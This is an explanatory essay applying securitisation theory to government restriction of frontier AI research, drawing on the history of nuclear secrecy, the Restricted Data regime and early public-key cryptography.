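# When states securitise AI research: the conditions for government control, closure or classification

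## What it means to securitise research

Governments fund some research and regulate its hazards, but they mostly leave researchers in universities and firms to choose their own questions and publish what they find. Occasionally, a government concludes that a field of research bears on the survival of the state, and it restricts who may do the work, learn the results or hold the tools. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival and winning acceptance for exceptional measures against it. Nuclear physics went through this in the 1940s, and the same may be happening now to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work that produces them.

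In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The state had bought no shares, seized no hardware and made no research secret, so "nationalisation", the word commentators often use, does not describe this intervention. An accurate description requires some theory and a few definitions.

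### A claim of threat, and its acceptance

Securitisation theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. It began with the complaint that by the early 1990s writers were applying the word "security" to welfare, the environment and personal identity, and that a word covering everything politically desirable no longer distinguishes anything. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver proposed treating security as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or the naming of a ship does. A state representative who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

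Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), built this into a method for telling securitisation from ordinary politicisation. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises the method. A *securitising actor*, typically a minister, a government or another influential figure, declares a threat to a *referent object*, the thing to be protected, which has a legitimate claim to survive. This is usually the state, but sometimes an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem. The actor asks an *audience*, which may be the public or other members of the elite, to accept *exceptional measures*, meaning steps outside the normal rules. For frontier AI, a commerce secretary might declare a threat to the country's computer networks or its military lead, and ask a legislature to accept an order that stops a company from selling a model it has already finished.

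An issue can be outside politics, within ordinary politics, or beyond ordinary politics, where urgency overrides the usual procedure. Most AI policy is within ordinary politics, where parties argue over it and governments deal with it through laws and budgets.

A speaker who declares a threat has made only a *securitising move*, and the issue stays in ordinary politics until an audience accepts the claim. Max gives an example in *High vs. Low AGI* (2025). The United States has framed Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, and the outcome depends on whether European firms, publics and policymakers believe it. Many of them have commercial interests in Chinese technology and good experiences with it, which compete with an abstract warning from abroad.

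A securitised threat can still be real. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet only terrorism became a reason to suspend civil rights. The theory explains why terrorism acquired this special status, but scholars disagree about whether it should have. Wæver was wary of securitisation because security language brings in a logic of threat and defence and gives the state a leading role. Some of his critics answer that a problem like climate change is grave enough to deserve that treatment.

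The criteria for successful securitisation are also less settled than textbook accounts suggest. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* (2016), finds several in the 1998 book. One passage makes emergency action and rule-breaking part of the definition. Another requires only that the actor argue the threat well enough to legitimise such action, whether or not it follows, and a third lets the audience decide. In her best reconstruction, the actor makes a move, the issue is securitised once the audience accepts it, and the securitisation "succeeds" once extraordinary measures follow. Floyd argues for dropping much of this. On her own account, it is enough that someone names a threat, a relevant agent changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by reference to that threat. She requires neither an approving audience nor a threat to survival.

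### What speech leaves out

The main criticism of the Copenhagen School is that it relied too heavily on words. Thierry Balzacq and others argue that a speech explains little without the setting in which people hear it and the routines through which officials act. *‘Securitization’ revisited* reviews the field and collects the objections, several of which matter for research policy.

The original theory barely describes the audience, and there is usually more than one. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own idea of a convincing claim. Paul Roe separates moral support from a formal mandate, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as his case. Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament, which gave him the mandate he needed. The review uses the term *enabling audience* for a body in Parliament's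 position, one that empowers somebody to act.

Whether an argument succeeds also depends on context. One that persuades a cabinet in wartime may sound absurd ten years later, and the speaker's office can matter more than the wording. The most far-reaching objection is that officials can securitise an issue with hardly any public speech, through databases, watch lists, procedures and routine statutes. Balzacq found that information-exchange systems in the European Union had turned some of their users into security professionals. Tugba Basaran studied airport waiting zones, which look like an exceptional policy but rest on ordinary laws. On this view, the tools often come before the political framing and shape it. For example, a government office that measures how well each new AI model can break into computers already has staff, thresholds and a reporting line before any minister calls AI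 a threat to survival.

The version of securitisation theory that works for studying research keeps the Copenhagen outline with two changes. First, it defines the audience as the enabling audience, meaning the people whose vote, signature or compliance a measure needs. Unlike Floyd, it doesn't drop the audience altogether, because that would hide the times when courts, legislatures and companies refuse, as they sometimes do. Second, it counts practices as well as speeches as evidence, because much of what states do to research happens in licensing offices.

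Floyd also offers a definition of "exceptional" for liberal democracies that an outsider can apply. A measure is exceptional when the legislature passes a new law against the threat or grants new emergency powers, or when the state applies its existing security apparatus or emergency legislation to an issue it has not dealt with before. Anything that existing non-emergency law already permits is ordinary. By this test the June 2026 directive was exceptional, even if the statute behind it was old, because the state applied its export controls to a new kind of object. Floyd concedes that autocracies are harder to judge because normal and exceptional rule are less distinct there, so for China the better evidence is what officials did and how they justified it.

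### The parts of frontier AI

A state can restrict AI research only by restricting particular things that the research uses or produces. Some of these are much easier to control by order than others.

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, is the most physical part of AI research that a state can control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for starting with compute because frontier training depends on huge, visible, expensive infrastructure and on chips from concentrated supply chains, so oversight can focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that two countries, the United States and China, control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A state can license chip sales, demand reports on large data centres or require permission for a training run above some size.

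Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. They are stored as a file, which can be enormous. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A state can order a developer to guard that file or forbid it to send the file abroad. But if the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone may download its weights, no order can recall all the copies once others have made them.

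Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train or run a model better, are even harder to control because a person can carry them in a conference paper or in memory. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher liken chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, and they think chips and algorithms need separate legal tools. They also think American courts are likely to protect algorithms as speech under the Constitution but unlikely to protect model weights.

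A state may restrict people because they carry the insights. It can refuse visas, demand security clearances or forbid certain hires. Export law can restrict them more subtly through the *deemed export*. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export even when it happens within an office in California.

Release to users is separate from release of weights. Most customers use a frontier model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines. A government can order the developer to cut off some of those customers and lift the order a week later, so release to users is the one component where a hasty decision is fairly easy to reverse.

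The last component is ownership of the developer itself. A majority owner can control all the other components, but only within that company, so a rival firm with its own chips and staff is unaffected.

### Control, closure, classification and nationalisation

Each of these four measures restricts a different thing.

| Measure | What the state restricts | What private developers keep |
|---|---|---|
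| Control | Who may use, receive or release a system | The company and the research |
| Closure | Whether a line of research goes on at all, or in which places and by which people | Other lines of research |
| Classification | Disclosure of specified information to uncleared people | The work itself, behind clearances |
| Hard nationalisation | Private ownership of a developer or its assets | Only what the new owner allows |

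Control, closure, classification and nationalisation need separate terms because they can occur separately. A state could buy a developer and publish everything the staff discover, which would be nationalisation without secrecy. A moratorium on one kind of experiment closes that line of research but leaves every earlier paper available. Classified research can thrive for decades in private firms whose employees hold clearances. Control is the lightest of the four on paper, though the June 2026 directive shows how much it can interrupt.

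The four measures can also be combined. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which the US government centralises development in a single project under its direct control. Such a project would probably need all four, since a monopoly on the work is pointless if outsiders can repeat it or insiders can publish it.

The word "nationalisation" causes the most confusion. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) divides it into custody of the system, authority over its release, control of access, and the final right to decide how the state may use it. Formal seizure is the most extreme form. When a state uses several instruments to gain increasing control over developers without owning them, this is usually called *soft nationalisation*. The essay forecasts that the United States will escalate this kind of control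 in stages.

Ordinary safety regulation can look much like control. Mark and Scher discuss *approval regulation*, under which a developer must demonstrate safety before it may train or release a model, much as aircraft makers and drug companies must satisfy their regulators. One way to tell safety regulation from control is to ask whether meeting the safety standard is enough. An airliner that meets the standard may fly for any airline, but export controls can keep a model that passes every safety test from certain customers, because the objection is to the recipient.

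The test works less well when the danger lies in the capability itself. A model that finds security holes in software may alarm a safety regulator because it works perfectly. Motives can also be mixed. Mark and Scher argue that approval rules would both reduce the risk of catastrophe and keep valuable intellectual property from rivals. Olaf Corry's term *riskification* helps somewhat. He uses it for permanent programmes that make a society less vulnerable to possible harms, as opposed to exceptional action against an enemy. Floyd objects that an analyst who sorts policies this way overrules what officials think they are doing. That is a fair objection to the label, but a permanent inspection scheme still affects researchers differently from an order for a worldwide cut-off within days.

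In principle, state support for industry is easier to distinguish from securitisation. Grants, cheap power, research contracts and fast building permits give developers resources without forbidding anything. A developer can legally turn down a subsidy and lose only the money, but it cannot legally ignore a control order. In practice, the distinction weakens as developers come to depend on the government for chips, power, permits and contracts, all of which the Cairo Review lists among leading labs' needs. A developer that relies on the state for its electricity permit has a lot to lose by refusing the state's requests, even when refusing is legal.

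### Three invented cases

A measure can be part of the process of securitisation without yet being a restriction. Suppose a government requires every developer of a large model to file a safety report before release. The developer may still train, publish, sell and hire as it likes, so the rule is mild regulation and none of the four measures. But the American executive order on AI of 2023 required such reports under the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950. On Floyd's definition, a state takes an exceptional step when it applies legislation of that sort to a new technology, even if the step restricts nothing. Such reports also give officials the information on which a later restriction would depend. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about the 2023 order, which it says fell well short of seizure but established the principle that powerful models are subject to exceptional state visibility.

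Suppose a research group finds a training method that cuts the cost of a frontier model by 90%, and a ministry forbids the group to publish it. If the ban makes it unlawful to disclose the method to anyone who lacks a clearance, this is classification. It is not closure, because the group may still use and improve the method. An order that also forbids anyone to use the method outside two approved laboratories would be closure, and one that forbids sending it to foreign nationals would be control. If the state does not intervene and the group keeps the method secret for commercial reasons, that is trade secrecy.

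Whether such a ban is lawful depends on the country's legal system. In the United States it would be a *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before publication. Mark and Scher regard a classification scheme for AI research as a classic example, presumptively unconstitutional unless the government can show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They see a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear weapons information is secret from its creation. Even if the courts uphold a ban, an order to one research group does not bind another that later discovers the same method, so a state that wants to control the idea itself has to classify the whole category of research.

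Finally, suppose the state buys 10% of a developer. Some ownership has changed hands, but nobody has lost permission to do anything. If the state pays for new shares, the purchase is closer to industrial support than to restriction. The Trump administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel is a precedent, and in early June 2026, according to the Cairo Review, Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI developers. If the contract attached to the shares includes a veto over model releases, the state has acquired control. The same veto would give it the same control with a 1% stake or none, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to how far a state has gone.

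### Five conditions for restriction

Securitisation theory describes how a state comes to restrict a field. It has much less to say about why one field and why at that moment. An argument with five premises tries to fill the gap:

1. Restriction is feasible. The field depends on some component that is scarce, visible or slow to copy, so the state can withhold it.
2. The state sees decisive military or economic value in the field. Officials think that having the technology, or denying it to a rival, could settle a conflict or a long competition.
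3. The state has the authority to act, through existing law, through emergency powers or through a new statute that it can get passed.
4. The state no longer trusts private custody. Officials think that the companies cannot keep the technology safe, or that they will not let the state use it as the state wishes.
5. The state expects to gain more than it loses, after counting slower research, departing scientists, angry allies and lost sales.

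If all five hold for some component, the state will probably restrict that component, with whatever measure its authority covers.

The argument is plausible, though not proven, because the absence of any one condition suggests a different outcome. A state that sees decisive value and trusts the companies can buy what it needs. A state that distrusts the companies but sees no decisive value turns to consumer protection or does nothing. A state can also meet the first four conditions yet hold back because it fears damaging what it wants to possess. The Cairo Review attributes that fear to Beijing, which could easily compel its developers but might then lose the best researchers from a nationalised laboratory.

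Private custody can also fail in two ways, and better security addresses only the first. A company may be too careless to keep its weights from spies. Or it may be careful but uncooperative, as the Pentagon judged Anthropic to be in early 2026, when the company would not support mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Feasibility and authority depend on facts about the world, such as whether chips can be traced and whether the statute, as courts read it, covers model weights. Decisive value, distrust and expected gain depend on what officials believe. AI may or may not decide wars, and a given company may or may not be leaking, but these facts affect what the state does only once officials have formed a view of them. Officials can also be wrong about feasibility and authority and go ahead anyway, so an attempt at restriction requires only that they believe all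 five conditions hold. The restriction will last only if it is in fact feasible and the state has the authority to impose it.

In securitisation theory, a state can act on a false belief because the theory requires only that an audience accept the claim, and acceptance depends on persuasion and trust. *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with the standard example, in which George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction. Such errors are more likely with frontier AI, partly because the evidence is often secret and the audience cannot check it. In the dispute behind the June 2026 directive, the government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. According to the Cairo Review, the government published no specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify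 broad restrictions. The restriction took effect while the two still disagreed.

The people who know most about the technology also have an interest in how dangerous it appears. Woodward and Rogoyski note that developers under pressure to raise enormous sums have mixed their product announcements with warnings about the dangers of their own models, particularly in cyber security. The warnings may well be accurate, but officials have to judge them without a disinterested expert to ask. Officials also have interests. Wæver observed that those in power can always try to securitise an issue to gain control over it.

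Some of these errors get corrected faster than others. A court can strike down an order that exceeds the state's authority, and if a rival copies the research, it will be clear that the restriction was never feasible. A mistaken belief in decisive value has no comparable check. If a government restricts a field and no disaster follows, its officials can credit the restriction, and nobody can test what would have happened without it.

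## How nuclear physics became secret

Physicists were keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, was the first to propose secrecy. In a chain reaction, a neutron breaks up an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that break up further nuclei, so a small amount of matter can release enormous energy. Szilard did not yet know of an element in which this would work, but he feared the consequences if there was one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his efforts from private papers and interviews. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret, and in the mid-1930s he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. Leading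 British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

### A pact among laboratories

In January 1939 news reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons, uranium would be the element Szilard was looking for. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

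On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris team was one of the few able to detect the neutrons. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered proposing that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. According to Weart, Szilard was more tentative in the letter, writing that physicists should perhaps take steps and that a cable would follow if they agreed on any. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi had also written to Paris without mentioning secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

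The Columbia group had just found the same thing. German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of March Szilard's circle cabled Paris a proper plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would establish who had made a discovery first. The journals would delay printing, and authors would circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Scientists would then have much less to lose by keeping their results secret, since whoever publishes second usually gets no credit. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its work. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly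 all the important American papers in physics.

Joliot-Curie's team refused in early April. They disliked secrecy in principle. The proposed pact was also unprecedented and, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, so they doubted that everyone would keep it. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American press release had wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced the French result, so the result already seemed to be public.

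A single refusal ended the pact. Columbia released its papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks the pact nearly succeeded. That may be generous, because it could have worked only until a laboratory outside it made the same measurement. But the measurement was hard, and few laboratories had a strong enough radioactive source, so even an imperfect pact might have delayed Germany somewhat.

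### The second attempt

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the neutral United States, publication went on almost as before. Szilard hoped that the advisory committee on uranium Washington had set up would impose some control. At a meeting in April 1940, however, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary on themselves. The government declined to restrict the field even though physicists were asking it to, apparently because few officials yet saw fission as a potential weapon.

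So the physicists went on by themselves. Their most important decision was to keep secret a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A nuclear reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and the moderator must absorb hardly any of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked him to keep it secret. Later in 1940 German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and concluded that it was too high. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

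This is the best evidence that the physicists' secrecy achieved anything, though American silence would not have hurt the Germans if they had measured correctly. Weart claims only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The silence affected allies too, since the British also came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to hold the paper back. A few weeks later, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process but had not connected it with fission. Colleagues, some of them from Britain, protested against the letter's publication.

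The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had just become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. Breit wrote to journal editors asking to see papers on fission before publication. His committee let the harmless ones through and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. Within weeks, and without any government involvement, the committee was censoring all American fission research.

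Breit's scheme was close to the one that had failed a year earlier, but France was now collapsing, and physicists who would have objected in peacetime felt almost at war. Breit also needed fewer people to agree, because he could work through a handful of editors, in effect the enabling audience, whereas Szilard had tried to bind every capable laboratory. But Breit's committee could not hide its own existence. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002) mentions a Soviet physicist who noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing articles on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

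Researchers disagree about how much credit Szilard deserves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Katja Grace's finding that his success was limited or ambiguous at best, although his campaign probably helped bring about the later censorship.

### The wartime monopoly

In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee, made up mostly of civilian scientists and administrators who would help the armed forces with new weapons. Many officers doubted that academics could keep secrets. To reassure them, the committee required oaths, secrecy pledges and clearances, and adopted *compartmentalisation*, the rule that each person receives only the information needed for his own task. Scientists later complained about this rule and usually blamed the army, but Quist traces it to the committee's science administrators.

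The army took over the uranium work in June 1942, and its Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, applied the rules far more strictly. Groves's staff divided blueprints so that no one could infer the whole design, and spread orders for raw materials among many suppliers. This was the first American secrecy system to cover large numbers of employees of private corporations and universities. Nearly all new atomic knowledge in the country now came from one government project, which made it easy to classify. Secrecy also had administrative uses. Groves said in 1954 that project leaders who knew everything would have drifted from one interesting problem to another, and his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later said secrecy was essential to keep outsiders from interfering with the command.

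Compartmentalisation also slowed the work. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. British scientists, who had no such rules, worked it out and told the Americans in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay the United States might have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. He was hardly a neutral witness, but there is other evidence of delay. The navy had a pilot plant that used heat to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235), and Groves knew of it by December 1942, yet the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. By Szilard's account, it did so only because at least two scientists broke the rules and passed on what they knew.

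In August 1945, days after Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report. Written by the physicist Henry Smyth, it explained the basic physics of the bomb and described the main ways of producing its materials, but left out the weapon's design and most of the engineering. The report also set a boundary for scientists, who could now discuss what it contained but risked prosecution if they went further. Officials had hardly needed such a boundary before because, as Quist points out, everything in the Manhattan Project was secret by default, and nobody thought much about what to classify until it was time to decide what to release.

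### Secret from birth

Controlling nuclear information in peacetime required a statute. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. One witness warned that in his experience the two were mixed together in "indescribable confusion". Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada, and Congress came to favour stricter control. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, controlled practically all information on atomic energy.

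The Act gave this information a new legal name, *Restricted Data*. The definition covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body with five members, decided it could safely publish.

Information is ordinarily classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it and an official decides that it should be secret. Neither condition applies to Restricted Data. Any fact that fits the definition is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, and the government can only choose whether to release it. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a private citizen who scribbles a weapon design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim the right to seize. The Act does not prohibit having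 the idea, but the citizen is not allowed to tell anyone who lacks authorisation, and without a clearance he might not be allowed to keep his own notes.

Defenders of this arrangement argued that a new atomic discovery might matter so much that the country could not wait for an official to classify it. Quist adds that virtually all atomic research in 1946 took place in government facilities, so a rule covering everyone's ideas hardly affected anyone outside them. It is unclear how far Congress meant to go. The Act never calls Restricted Data "classified". The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Physics World's review of his book *Restricted Data*, writes only that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret.

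The state also controlled the physical work, from uranium ore to finished weapons, and owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country. This combined hard nationalisation, closure and classification, and it met little industrial resistance because no private nuclear industry existed yet. For the same reason, the 1946 Act is weak evidence about the fourth condition for restriction, distrust of private custody.

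By the early 1950s, the disadvantages of the monopoly were becoming apparent. Companies saw a market in nuclear electricity but could not design reactors without secret data. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Some were already managing without American help. The Netherlands and Norway, which had asked Washington for classified information in 1946, built a joint reactor in 1951. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in 1965 that other countries had their own uranium and scientists, and that if the United States refused to supply them, someone else might do so with fewer safeguards.

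The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore admitted private industry but kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged. However, the commission could now declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk", whereas previously it had to find no adverse effect on security at all. From April 1955, a company could also apply for an access permit to see Restricted Data relevant to civilian uses in its own business. In 1964, Congress let private firms own fissionable material as well. The state had given up much of its property but kept its authority over information, including information that firms might produce with their own money.

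### Private research under the Act

At first nobody challenged that authority. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Three later cases further show how the law could restrict private work.

The gas centrifuge was the most serious of them commercially. It spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the heavier and lighter kinds separate. The Manhattan Project dropped the method because its trial machines kept breaking down, and chose gaseous diffusion, which works but needs vast plants. After the war, Gernot Zippe and other captured scientists solved many of the centrifuge's problems in the Soviet Union. Zippe later worked on an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr,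 2015) uses declassified files to show how alarm spread from there. In February 1960 Union Carbide, which ran the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, reported that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. It would need about four megawatts of power, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds or perhaps thousands. The company estimated that an industrial country could produce weapons-grade uranium in about five years, and that a country with little industry could, with outside help, do so in about eight.

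The best centrifuge research was in West Germany, so an American secrecy order would have been useless by itself. In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement to classify the work. John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suspected that control might be almost impossible but thought it "worth trying".

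In the United States, four companies held access permits for private research on centrifuges. According to Quist, the commission asked them to stop in the mid-to-late 1960s, and they complied. The request went beyond classification, because it sought to end private research by companies that already had permission to see the secrets. No court had to decide whether the commission could have forced them to stop. The companies were badly placed to refuse, since their research depended on government permits. A task force reported in January 1967 that only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons.

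In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* refused to withhold an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, had no clearance and no access to Restricted Data. The government sued, and a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction that blocked publication during the case. After essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, the government dropped its suit and the injunction ended, so no higher court ruled on the constitutional question of prior restraint. By Quist's count, it was the only time the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply.

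The episode gives both sides some support. A judge did enforce the born-secret rule against a magazine, at least provisionally. But an injunction binds only the people it names, and by suing, the government publicised that it thought Morland's article was worth suppressing. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the more basic question of whether the secret of the hydrogen bomb was still a secret if an outsider could work it out.

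In the third case, the owners cooperated. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, since 1992. An American company, USEC, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), published on 26 June 2001 in the Federal Register, the official journal of the US government, announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified parts of the privately generated information about the process as Restricted Data. Neither company contested the decision. A rule adopted in 1998, after public criticism, had required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make such decisions personally and to announce them.

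Secrecy News later retracted its claim, also made in other accounts, that SILEX was a unique event. A Department of Energy official recalled at least one other laser enrichment process, and a former official remembered that in the early 1970s the government had treated some of the laser fusion work of KMS Fusion, a private company, as classified. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission instructed anyone who demonstrated a new method of separating isotopes to notify it and receive guidance on classification. Quist explains that research on other new methods could begin in the open and became secret once it showed a reasonable prospect of producing useful quantities, so this information was classified in "adolescence" rather than at birth.

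Classification did not end the SILEX business. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a commercial plant in North Carolina that would use the process, over the objections of arms control groups. The companies could work under security clearances and still hope to sell enriched uranium, whereas Morland had only the information to sell.

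### What the secrecy achieved

Wartime secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and other spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians disagree about how much time this saved. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, a difference of two or three years at most. This estimate depends on guesses about how fast Soviet industry could have produced plutonium. Hatz describes a more pessimistic reading by the philosopher Toby Ord, who infers from the Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

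If the saving was only a few years, knowledge of the design was not the main obstacle. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the hardest task had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, and that building the bomb was easier once the material was available. According to CERN Courier, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had tried to warn policymakers that the ideas could not stay secret and that many nations would be able to make bombs if they could get fissionable material. The basic physics had never been secret. By the end of April 1939, physicists had published that fission releases neutrons, roughly how many, and which form of uranium splits most readily.

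Mark and Scher are more favourable to secrecy. They suggest that the success of Restricted Data may be indirect, and note that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else possessing one. But governments restricted fissile material over the same decades, so we cannot tell from the record which restriction limited the spread of weapons. The *Progressive* case is slight evidence that the restrictions on material mattered more, because an outline of the hydrogen bomb has been in print since 1979 and no private group is known to have built one.

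Secrecy mattered as well as control of material, because some of the most valuable secrets were about how to make the material. Diffusion plants were so large and expensive that few countries could build one even with the plans. The centrifuge made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, so knowledge of how to build one became more dangerous. Between 1955 and 1978 the government itself declassified a great deal of nuclear information, partly to help industry, and some of it proved more useful to would-be nuclear states than expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to worries about such information spreading, and in 1981 Congress passed a law that let the Department of Energy control some declassified information again. The department's own rules excluded documents that were already widely available.

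The centrifuge agreement of 1960 lasted about fifteen years before Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole the technology. British experts had warned from the start that published research was already enough to build inefficient centrifuges, so secrecy may explain only part of that delay. To enrich uranium for weapons, Pakistan needed dual-use equipment as well as the stolen designs, and Khan and his associates bought it abroad through secret procurement networks. In the 1980s and 1990s, his organisation supplied Iran with designs and equipment.

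## Cryptography and virology: attempts to restrict open science

Congress made nuclear physics secret when nearly all the research took place in government facilities. Cryptographers and virologists were already publishing from universities when officials tried to restrict them, so the officials had to interrupt normal work. The US government tried to restrict cryptography for more than twenty years before giving up most of its controls in 2000. It failed to prevent publication of the details of two bird flu experiments in 2012, but it has since halted other virology research by refusing to fund it.

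### An invention made twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Public-key encryption removes this step. The receiver makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. The method relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

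James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was the first to think of encryption without a shared secret. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier traces the idea to an older scheme in which the receiver adds his own signal to the line and then subtracts it, so the sender needs no key. The US government had promptly classified that scheme. Ellis's report of January 1970 proved that his idea was possible, but his method needed impractically large tables.

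Cocks (1973) gave a practical version in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The receiver picks two primes and sends their product, N, to the sender. The sender turns the message into numbers, raises each one to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone who knows the primes can easily recover the message, but an eavesdropper who sees only N must, as far as is known, factor it first. Malcolm Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) added another scheme. He conceded that it was secure only as long as nobody found a good algorithm for the interceptor's problem, and remarked that every method of encryption depends on something of this sort.

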